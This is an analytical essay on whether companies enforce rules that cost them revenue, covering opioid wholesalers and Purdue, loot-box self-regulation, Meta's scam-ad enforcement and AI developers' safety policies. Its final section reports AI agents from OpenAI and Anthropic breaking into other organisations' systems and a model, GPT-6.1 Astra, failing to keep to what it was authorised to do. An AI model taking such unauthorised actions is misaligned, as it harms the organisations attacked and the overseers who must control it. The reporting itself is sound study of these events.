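The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Red Flags and Warning Signs Ignored* (2018), a staff report on five wholesalers in West Virginia, found that companies set some limits on pharmacies' orders arbitrarily, or set them very high with little or no written reason. They raised others without properly checking the pharmacy's explanation, and sometimes did not enforce the limit at all. One of the five had no formal system for monitoring orders and relied on employees' judgement. Several sent the DEA lists of large orders they had already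 shipped, or the names of pharmacies they had already dropped, so these reports could not stop a delivery.

The committee warned that its case studies may not represent the companies' conduct elsewhere. But the Justice Department found similar conduct in Colorado. It said in 2017 that McKesson had filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs there between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

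### One pharmacy in Kermit

In two years, wholesalers sent nearly 9 million opioid pills to Sav-Rite, a single pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 406 people. That is about 12,300 pills a day, or 30 for every resident. People also came from elsewhere, so the town consumed less than that, but a wholesaler could hardly have missed the volume.

McKesson was one of the suppliers. In 2007 its monitoring programme set a standard limit of 8,000 pills a month for hydrocodone, and that year it delivered an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day to Sav-Rite. The sum is simple:

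- 9,650 pills a day is about 290,000 a month.
- 290,000 is about 36 times the limit of 8,000.
- If McKesson had kept to its limit, it would have taken three years to deliver what it delivered in an average month.

Enforcing the limit would have cost McKesson about 97% of its hydrocodone sales to the pharmacy. McKesson might also have lost the pharmacy's other business, because a pharmacy usually buys most of its medicines from one wholesaler and can move the whole account if that wholesaler refuses an order. The profit given up (g) in the earlier inequality can therefore include profit on ordinary drugs such as antibiotics. Federal agents raided Sav-Rite in 2009, and its owner later went to prison for six months.

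A wholesaler that stopped supplying a suspect pharmacy lost the business without necessarily preventing any harm. The committee found that when some companies cut off suspect pharmacies, others supplied them instead, either because they had not checked the pharmacies properly or because they ignored what they found.

Early penalties changed little. In 2007 and 2008 the DEA reached settlements with all three big wholesalers, two of which paid fines of millions of dollars. All three tightened their policies, but large shipments to West Virginia continued. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 and $150 million in 2017. The second payment was less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, though wholesalers keep only a small part of revenue as profit.

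### Who else could have stopped it?

The wholesalers' main defence is that they filled orders from licensed pharmacies, which filled prescriptions from licensed doctors. They never saw the patients and were badly placed to overrule a doctor's judgement about pain. In July 2022 a federal judge accepted much of this argument in a case brought by Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia. He found that doctors' good-faith prescribing had determined the volume of pills. An appeals court overturned his decision in October 2025.

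The companies also argue that the DEA had better information than they did. Makers and wholesalers report their sales to a DEA database called ARCOS, so the agency could see every supplier's deliveries to a pharmacy, while each wholesaler saw only its own. The agency also registered the pharmacies and set the quotas for making the pills. The defence is strongest where a pharmacy split its orders among several suppliers to keep each one small. It does not work for Sav-Rite, because McKesson's deliveries there were 36 times the company's own limit.

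The committee agreed that the DEA shared the blame. The agency had data showing the growing problem in West Virginia, but it did not use ARCOS to look for suspicious pharmacies, and it followed up poorly on the warnings that wholesalers did send. It also made less use of its strongest civil power, the order that immediately suspends a company's or doctor's registration. The number of these orders fell from dozens in 2011 to a handful in 2015. The committee blamed this partly on disputes within the agency, whose lawyers had begun to ask for more evidence, such as testimony from medical experts. In 2016, after lobbying by the wholesalers, Congress made such orders harder to issue. That bill had gone through the same House committee, which may have made it easier for the committee to concentrate on the agency's mistakes.

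Purdue's critics disagreed along similar lines. Bill Cassidy, then a Republican congressman, thought Purdue had no duty to give its list to the DEA and asked why the agency had not made its own. The DEA could have done so, but unlike Purdue, it didn't have sales representatives who had been inside the doctors' waiting rooms.

### The 2022 settlement

In 2022 the three big wholesalers agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years to settle claims by states and local governments. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion for its part in selling opioids. The wholesalers' agreement became binding through court orders, and it changed who controls the thresholds:

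- The wholesalers must still set a limit for each pharmacy, but the method has to take account of things such as the pharmacy's size, and staff must document why they raise a limit.
- They must not ship an order that they identify as suspicious, and must report it.
- Sales staff may not decide on limits or suspicious orders, and the pay of compliance staff may not depend on sales.
- The three companies must send their data to an independent clearinghouse, which combines them so that a pharmacy cannot hide its total by splitting its orders.
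- An outside monitor checks compliance.

Most of these terms address a specific failure at Purdue or the wholesalers. The ban on sales staff taking part would have stopped the kind of request that put Prescriber 7 back on the visiting list. The clearinghouse reduces the advantage a wholesaler gains by taking on a customer that others have dropped.

It is hard to tell how many diverted pills or deaths the new terms have prevented. American doctors cut opioid prescriptions per person by almost half between 2012 and 2020, so most of the fall came before the settlement. By 2022 illegally made fentanyl caused most overdose deaths, and limits on pharmacy orders don't directly affect its supply. The three wholesalers serve nearly the whole country, so there are few places without the new terms to use as a comparison.

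The drawbacks showed up sooner. Pharmacists told the New York Times in 2023 that wholesalers were cancelling or limiting orders for legitimate patients. The limits apply to controlled drugs in general, so they also affected medicines for anxiety and attention disorders. The settlement bars wholesalers from telling a pharmacy its limit, so that the pharmacy can't order up to just below it. An honest pharmacist may therefore not know that a limit is close until an order fails to arrive, and patients may have to find another pharmacy.

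These complaints are what one would expect from the new incentives, though they don't show how many patients went without treatment, and shortages of some of the same drugs added to the problem. Before the settlement, a wholesaler that blocked a good order lost a sale, while one that shipped a bad order usually lost nothing. Now shipping a bad order can violate a court order, and when a wholesaler blocks a good order, most of the harm falls on the patient.

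### Purdue's end in 2026

Purdue's settlement took much longer. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, and a judge approved a plan in 2021 under which the Sacklers would have paid $4.3 billion and received lifetime protection from lawsuits. Connecticut and several other states objected, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026), and the US Supreme Court rejected the protection in 2024. The states then negotiated a larger settlement of $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers.

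The settlement took effect on 1 May 2026, three days after the criminal sentence. Purdue paid about $900 million and the Sacklers $1.5 billion, and the family owes another $1.4 billion by May 2029 and more after that. The delay was worth a lot to the owners, who paid their first instalment 19 years after the first guilty plea. The settlement sets aside $865 million for individual victims, but many have struggled to claim it, according to Reuters' *Purdue Pharma to be sentenced, paving way for opioid settlement* (2026). One mother told the sentencing hearing that she expected nothing because she could not find 23-year-old records of her son's prescription.

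The settlement also requires Purdue and the Sacklers to publish more than 30 million documents, which may show more clearly who overruled the company's reviewers and why. The Sacklers can no longer sell opioids in the United States.

A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over Purdue's drugs, including its opioids. A non-profit foundation owns it, and money left after expenses goes to the foundation and to state, local and tribal governments for work against opioid addiction. Knoa still earns money when a doctor prescribes too much OxyContin. But a court order bars it from marketing opioids, lobbying or basing anyone's pay on opioid sales, and an independent monitor checks that it obeys, according to the New York Attorney General (*Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma*).

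## Do games companies and Meta enforce rules that cost them revenue?

Games companies and Meta mostly don't enforce such rules unless somebody outside the company makes it expensive to ignore them. In the second half of 2024, fewer than one in ten of the top-earning iPhone games that sold random rewards in Britain gave the odds for all of those rewards, although their industry's own rules require it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, bans advertisements for scams, yet in late 2024 its staff projected that scams and other banned advertising would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue. Apple and Meta, like the opioid wholesalers, earn money on the sales they have promised to police.

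### Loot boxes and gambling

A loot box is a video game purchase with a random result. The player pays and might get a common costume or a very rare footballer. Many games sell a virtual currency, such as gems, that players spend on loot boxes, which makes the real price harder to follow.

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to have more gambling problems. *Lifting the Lid on Loot-Boxes* (Close and Lloyd, 2021), a review for the British charity GambleAware, found this link in 12 of 13 studies. The correlation across pooled studies is modest, at about 0.26, and surveys can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. The review also found that about 5% of buyers supplied half the revenue, and that about a third of those heavy spenders counted as problem gamblers. A rule that made only the problem gamblers spend less could therefore cost a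 games company a lot.

### What the industry promised

In 2020 the age-rating boards ESRB, in North America, and PEGI, in Europe, introduced a label that reads "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) applies the same label in online shops such as Google Play. Apple requires games in its App Store to publish the odds of each reward.

In July 2022 the British government asked games companies to regulate loot boxes themselves and said it would consider legislation if they did not improve. A year later Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles and gave companies 12 months to adopt them. Companies promised to stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent or knowledge, to disclose loot boxes before a player downloads the game, and to publish the odds. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Research reveals “non-existent”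 enforcement of industry-led standards on loot boxes*, they also promised lenient refunds to parents. Mobilegamer.biz reports that Ukie said companies that ignored the principles could face "severe fines" and removal from app stores.

### What the audits found

Leon Xiao, a legal researcher, has run most of the checks on these rules. For *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023), he compared the labels that the ESRB and PEGI had given the same games. More than 60% of the games labelled by one board lacked the other's label, although the boards used essentially identical criteria, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Study*. He then checked 100 Google Play games known to contain loot boxes, and 71 had no label.

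One of the main reasons was that the label did not apply to older games (*Lawyer claims lack of compliance by game makers*, 2023), which earn much of the money. Of the 41 games with loot boxes among Britain's 50 highest-grossing iPhone games in January 2024, 40 were still in the top 100 six months later.

Apple's rule on odds worked somewhat better. *What are the odds?* found loot boxes in 75 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain in mid-2021, and 64% of those 75 disclosed odds. An earlier check in China, where the law requires disclosure, had found odds for 95.6% of games, though most made them hard to find. Apple takes a 15% to 30% commission on every loot box sale, so it would lose money if it removed the games that broke its rule.

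*Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) is the most detailed audit. It used two lists of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain, one from 18 January 2024 and one from 18 July, the day the industry's loot box principles took effect. Xiao and Lund played each game for an hour, giving their age as 17 if asked, and found loot boxes in 83 games on the first list and 81 on the second.

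| Share of games with loot boxes that | January 2024 list | July 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a parent's consent before selling a loot box to a 17-year-old | 0% | 0% |
| Disclosed loot boxes on the App Store page | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Gave odds for at least one loot box | 59.0% | 63.0% |
| Gave odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

The consent figure for July rises to 12.5% if it includes games that lock out anyone who says they are under 18. Most of these games let the player try again with a different age. Every game that disclosed its loot boxes did so in text that shoppers could see only after tapping "more".

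Some of the scores are low because the definition was broad. Many games gave odds for their main loot box but not for smaller random purchases, and Ukie's wording covered a Minecraft feature that it almost certainly wasn't meant to cover. The 63% probably better reflects whether companies tried to comply, and the 8.6% whether they followed the rule as written.

Xiao also tested whether anyone would act on a breach. On 25 June 2024 he sent Ukie and the government a list, with screenshots, of games that broke the rules on disclosing loot boxes and their odds. Officials later told him that Ukie had contacted the app stores. But when he and Lund checked again after 18 July, all 81 games on the list were still on sale. Of the 72 that had not disclosed their loot boxes and still sold them, 11 had added a disclosure. None of the 70 with missing odds had fully corrected the problem.

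Some of the companies that helped to design the principles broke them too, though they are very unlikely to have misunderstood them. Electronic Arts and Take-Two left out odds in some games, and Activision Blizzard King did not disclose loot boxes on the App Store page for Call of Duty: Mobile.

### The industry's response

In December 2023 Ukie declined to say in advance what result it would count as success. It also objected that the consent test ignored controls on the phone itself, such as Apple's "Ask to Buy", which sends a child's purchases to a parent for approval. The objection has some force because the principle refers to controls that companies introduce to parents through start-up and "unboxing", which sounds more like a phone or console setting than a warning inside a game. But Ask to Buy usually shows the parent a purchase of gems, not the loot box the child buys with them.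 Bandai Namco asked players of a Dragon Ball game not to use the feature because the game did not support it.

The objection doesn't apply to the odds or the App Store pages. After the audit came out, Ukie questioned Xiao's motives and methods, according to Mobilegamer.biz. Xiao isn't neutral, since he campaigns for stricter law and files complaints against companies. But he and Lund published their method and 80% pass mark before collecting the data, and no result on the three rules came close to that mark.

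### Why so few companies complied

Adding a sentence to an App Store page takes a few minutes, so cost does not explain why three-quarters of the games lacked one. The expected penalty in the earlier inequality was close to zero. Ukie has no power to fine a company or remove a game. The app stores can remove games, but their own rules do not require parental consent, so nobody can enforce the parental consent principle.

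Complaints to advertising regulators were more effective, though each dealt with a single game. Hutch Games disclosed the loot boxes in F1 Clash after a ruling by Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, and MY.GAMES added both a disclosure and odds to Rush Royale after a complaint in the Netherlands. In the July sample, 28% of the games that researchers had previously examined disclosed loot boxes on their App Store page, but none of the 13 newly examined games did. Less famous games probably comply less often.

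A law does not guarantee compliance. Belgium has treated paid loot boxes as illegal gambling since 2018, yet 82 of its 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still sold them in mid-2022. When South Korea enforced its law requiring games to disclose loot box odds, Electronic Arts responded by publishing precise figures such as 0.045%, or about one in 2,200. In Britain, the company gave similar odds only as "<1%".

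### Meta's ban on scam advertising

Meta's advertising rules ban scams, illegal gambling, illegal goods and various other products. On 6 November 2025 Reuters published the first of several reports on internal documents about how Meta enforced these rules (reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Staff had projected that ads for scams, illegal gambling and banned goods would together supply 10.1% of revenue in 2024, or about $16 billion. By internal estimates, scam ads with clear signs of fraud were shown 15 billion times a day and brought in about $7 billion a year.

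Meta's software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster, and Meta banned the advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95%. If Meta chose that threshold by weighing wrongful bans against missed fraudsters, it treated banning one honest advertiser as equally bad as leaving 19 fraudulent ones in business (0.95 / 0.05 = 19).

Suspected fraudsters below the threshold had to bid more in Meta's advertising auctions. Meta therefore sold fewer scam ads but earned more from each one. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said tests of this policy showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue overall. The policy may well have reduced fraud, but it also let probable fraudsters keep paying to reach victims.

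Meta blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders ("High Value Accounts") could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

In the first half of 2025, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspect advertisers from taking actions that would lose more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million out of $90 billion. If banned ads still supplied 10.1% of revenue, they brought in about $9 billion over those six months, and the team could give up about 1.5% of that. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The team's manager described it at the time as one of its "specific revenue guardrails".

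The documents also show that Meta aimed to cut banned advertising to 7.3% of revenue by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Meeting the first target would reduce revenue by far more than 0.15% unless other advertisers filled the gap. Even the 2027 target would leave more than half of the original share in place.

### Meta's reply

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later found the true number to be lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads. He declined to give the corrected figure. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. By October 2026, Meta was citing more than 159 million removals in a year.

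The fall in user reports is a better measure than the number of removals, which can go up because Meta is catching more scams or because scammers are posting more. But reports also depend on whether users think reporting is worth the trouble. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudulent messages, a different kind of scam. Users who had that experience may have stopped reporting.

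### The crackdown in China

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is stronger evidence that it could have done more. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on Meta's ads in 2024, mostly through agencies, to reach customers abroad. Meta calculated that about 19% of that revenue came from banned ads. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. At 2024 spending levels, that ten-point reduction was worth about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly 1% of Meta's total revenue.

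Staff then wrote that Meta had asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. In May 2025, staff decided against punishing the agencies behind a new rise in banned ads because "the revenue impact is too high".

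### What leaked documents can prove

Internal documents are good evidence of what staff believed, which choices they thought they had, and what managers told them to do and when. They make it hard for Meta to argue that nobody knew about the scams. Estimates that Meta's staff wrote for internal use are also less likely than a campaigner's to exaggerate the company's failings.

The leaked files are weaker evidence that the estimates were right or that Meta carried out every plan. Reuters could not learn exactly what Zuckerberg had said about China, or whether he had read a briefing on advertiser checks that staff prepared for him. Whoever leaked the files may have left out some showing decisions in favor of safety. Without similar leaks from Google or TikTok, it's hard to tell how unusual Meta is, though its staff concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms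 than on Google.

The reporter Jeff Horwitz also ran a test that didn't depend on the documents. He told three advertising agencies, some of them official Meta partners, that he wanted to break the rules, and paid each no more than $30 to open an account. His ads, which asked whether people wanted a 10% weekly return, reached more than 20,000 users in a week. One test can't show how often this happens, but Meta's systems let the ads run even though they were a crude version of a familiar scam.

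### Running the inequality on Meta's figures

Meta's staff regarded fines for scam ads as certain and expected them to total up to $1 billion, so in the earlier inequality p is close to 1 and L is at most $1 billion. The scam ads with "higher legal risk" alone brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Even if Meta were fined $1 billion every year, these ads would bring in $7 billion a year. According to a document from November 2024, this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The same document states that Meta's leaders decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than promise to vet advertisers more. Stone denied that this was company policy.

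But the profit Meta would give up (g) is smaller than the $7 billion in revenue, because when Meta blocks a scam ad, the next-highest bidder takes its place and, in a crowded auction, pays almost as much. Ignoring enforcement costs, Meta would save money by preventing scam ads to avoid $1 billion in fines if honest advertisers replaced more than about 86% of the lost revenue. This calculation also omits the losses when scams drive away users and advertisers, the cost that Stone emphasised.

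Meta estimated that checking the identity of every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who failed could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. It chose not to introduce the checks, although staff thought they could do so in any country within six weeks. Another internal analysis estimated that proposed European and British rules making Meta liable for users' losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is close to the total cost of checking advertisers and blocking those who failed, so such a law could have changed Meta's decision.

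Google announced in 2020 that it would verify all its advertisers, and says it has now verified more than 90% of them. So an advertising company can accept the cost of verification before every country requires it.

### Taiwan and Japan

Taiwan's regulators told Meta that it would be legally required to verify all advertisers and pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff worked out that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and the company rushed to comply. The government reports that scam ads involving investments fell by 96% and those involving impersonation by 94%, though it had also introduced its own scanning system and a public reporting site. Meta's tests in places that required verification found a smaller immediate fall of up to 29%. Taiwan collected only about $590,000 in 2025, so the threat of fines probably had more effect than the fines themselves.

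When an advertiser could not show an ad in Taiwan, Meta's software showed it more often to people in other countries, which moved some of the harm abroad and recovered much of the revenue.

In Japan, Meta avoided a law requiring verification. Staff learned that officials were checking for scams by searching its public library of ads, so they ran the same searches and deleted the suspicious results. They wrote that the aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform, as Stone pointed out, but staff concentrated the deletions where officials were looking. Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States and Europe.

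### The lawsuits of 2026

The documents led to a series of lawsuits. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued Meta in April 2026, and Santa Clara County, California, sued in May. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue (Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). Santa Clara alleges that scams on Meta's platforms cost Californians more than $2.5 billion in 2024 (CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California*). It also argues that Meta deceived the public by promising rigorous checks (CNA's *California county sues Meta over scam ads*). Meta says it will fight the cases and that they ignore its work against scams.

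Meta's main legal defense is Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what others post. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation disputes Meta's claim to immunity. Private plaintiffs have struggled. A federal judge dismissed an investors' class action over scams on Facebook because federal securities law barred their state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*. In a suit by two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated, a judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling" (Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

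Meta has fared much worse against states over other harms. In August it agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle claims that it had designed its platforms to addict children, according to *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026). *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that on 21 October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled consumers about privacy. Neither sum was for scam ads, and an appeal could reduce the second. But $25 billion is about three and a half years of the high-risk scam revenue, so Meta's estimate of $1 billion may have been far too low.

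The New Mexico verdict also covered Meta's statements that it removed hate speech and misinformation. Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico’s $25 Billion Meta Penalty* objects that this punishes Meta for imperfect enforcement, which no platform with billions of posts can avoid. That is a fair defence of honest mistakes, but a much weaker one of limiting how much revenue the enforcement team may cost the company. A company that fears such penalties could enforce its published rules better, but it could also promise less in them.

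## Have AI developers kept the safety policies they set for themselves?

AI developers have kept many of their promises, mostly the ones that cost little or help to sell their products. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, also paused some of their work over safety concerns. But both had already loosened their rules in case a rival moved faster, and they paused only after their systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

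### What the policies contain

A large AI developer usually has two kinds of self-set policy. Its usage policy is a harm list for customers, who may not, for example, use the product to build weapons or make sexual images of children. Its frontier safety policy covers the developer's own conduct as its most capable ("frontier") models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's version of April 2025 works like this:

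1. OpenAI lists the dangerous capabilities it will track. They are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up the development of AI itself.
2. It sets two thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open a new one. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
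3. It tests new models against the thresholds.
4. A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development too.
5. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. The board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI therefore writes the list, chooses the tests, runs them and judges the results. The thresholds leave it plenty of discretion, because no test can show exactly when a model makes a cyberattack easier. In February 2026 OpenAI used that discretion to treat its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution, according to the model's system card, the safety report published with it.

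Anthropic's policy uses "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. In May 2025 it applied level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous answers, but this software uses computing power and sometimes blocks legitimate biology questions. Anthropic knew of no attack that forced it to act, so this is fairly good evidence that the policy changed what the company did.

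The level also required better protection for the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic met its own standard partly by narrowing this requirement about a week before the announcement, so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to systems that handle the weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, pointed out the change.

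### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies made eight promises, which included testing models for dangers, protecting weights, and reporting what their models can and can't do, but nobody was assigned to check whether they kept them.

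Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

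The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. The second group had only two months less to prepare, so the gap probably reflects how close each company already was to doing what it promised.

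The average score for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Results on single questions were uneven, as the table shows.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses it is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
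| Share safety information with government | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which is also good advertising. Few published anything about work that customers never see.

These scores measure disclosure, and a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from the promise on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish what they did, and they have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some promises also barely applied to the companies that made them. Several signatories do not mainly develop models and may have had few model weights to protect. Others got full marks for watermarking audio and images because their models produce neither. Still, at least one company published enough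 to earn points on each question about weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. FedScoop made this point in late 2024 in *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, for which it asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments under President Trump. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

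The closest thing to a newer score came in December 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants AI development to slow down, graded eight developers on safety more broadly. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google's AI division a C, and Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, a D. The same month, some of the researchers behind the White House scores published a new edition of their index of how open developers are about their models. The average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall came from harder questions, but the scores don't suggest that companies were becoming more open.

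Some promises are hard to check from published documents. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after the team's leaders had left, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI could not use the team's chips for products.

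### Rules that depend on rivals

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI reasoned that holding back its own system does less to protect people once a dangerous one is available elsewhere.

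Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were moving so fast. In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

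The argument is partly right. If three companies sell a model that helps people make a weapon, a fourth protects hardly anyone by refusing to sell one. Lenox describes the same problem in the chemical industry, where a company that pays for safety cannot prevent a rival's accident. Anthropic may also have preferred a weaker rule it expected to follow over a strict one it expected to break.

Making a pause depend on what rivals do doesn't make sense for every risk. If a company's own AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breaks into someone's network, the victim is harmed just as much even if a rival's agent might have done the same. A condition that depends on rivals can also fail for every company at once. Suppose four companies are within three months of each other and each will pause only if it is six months ahead. None of them will pause, however dangerous the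 models become, and each can truthfully say that it doesn't have the required lead. Each company also judges for itself how far ahead it is.

According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been the most vocal advocate of slowing the whole industry together. That fits the argument Anthropic made in February, since a joint slowdown would keep it from falling behind by slowing down alone.

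### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Over the next two months both companies stopped some of their work.

The table draws on Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and a report by the Press Trust of India (all 2026). Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in simulated settings called environments and learns from its successes.

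| Date | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its new model, GPT-6 Astra, that did not meet tighter controls | Not stated |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
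| 31 August (announced) | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (AP, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*).

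These decisions to shelve finished or nearly finished models probably cost the developers a lot, because they compete to have the best model and a few weeks' delay can send customers to a rival. The decisions are stronger evidence that developers will give up revenue or market position to follow a rule than anything the White House scoring could detect.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. OpenAI stopped the non-compliant work on Astra in August, when it said it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical for cyberattacks. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later it released the model with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted to a small group. So the rule helped change how OpenAI built and sold the model, but OpenAI still decided when the safeguards were good enough.

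The timing of the pauses suggests that the companies' safety policies did not cause them. Every pause came after an intrusion that had already harmed the companies. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. OpenAI already had its framework then. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so the pledge can't explain the decision.

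By late summer the intrusions had become costly to the developers. An organisation that discovers a break-in can often trace it, and Hugging Face announced the attack within days, so in the earlier inequality p was high and the delay was short. A legal group and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI over the attack. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Business customers also won't give an agent access to their systems if it may act outside its instructions, so GPT-6.1 Astra's fault is a commercial defect as well as a safety one.

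The pauses therefore resemble Samsung's withdrawal of the Note7 more than a company stopping a harm it profits from. OpenAI deserves more credit than Samsung for GPT-6.1 Astra, since it acted on its own tests before the public had the model. But a model's help in planning a biological attack would be much harder to trace than a hack of a company, and the damage could far exceed what any developer could pay. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence of whether a company would give up a release over that kind of risk. Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4 is more relevant, though adding safeguards costs much less than not selling the model.

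### Usage rules for Claude and Grok

Anthropic kept a usage rule that hurt its business in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause. The rule barred customers from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The US Defense Department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, demanded that it lift these limits, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic sued.

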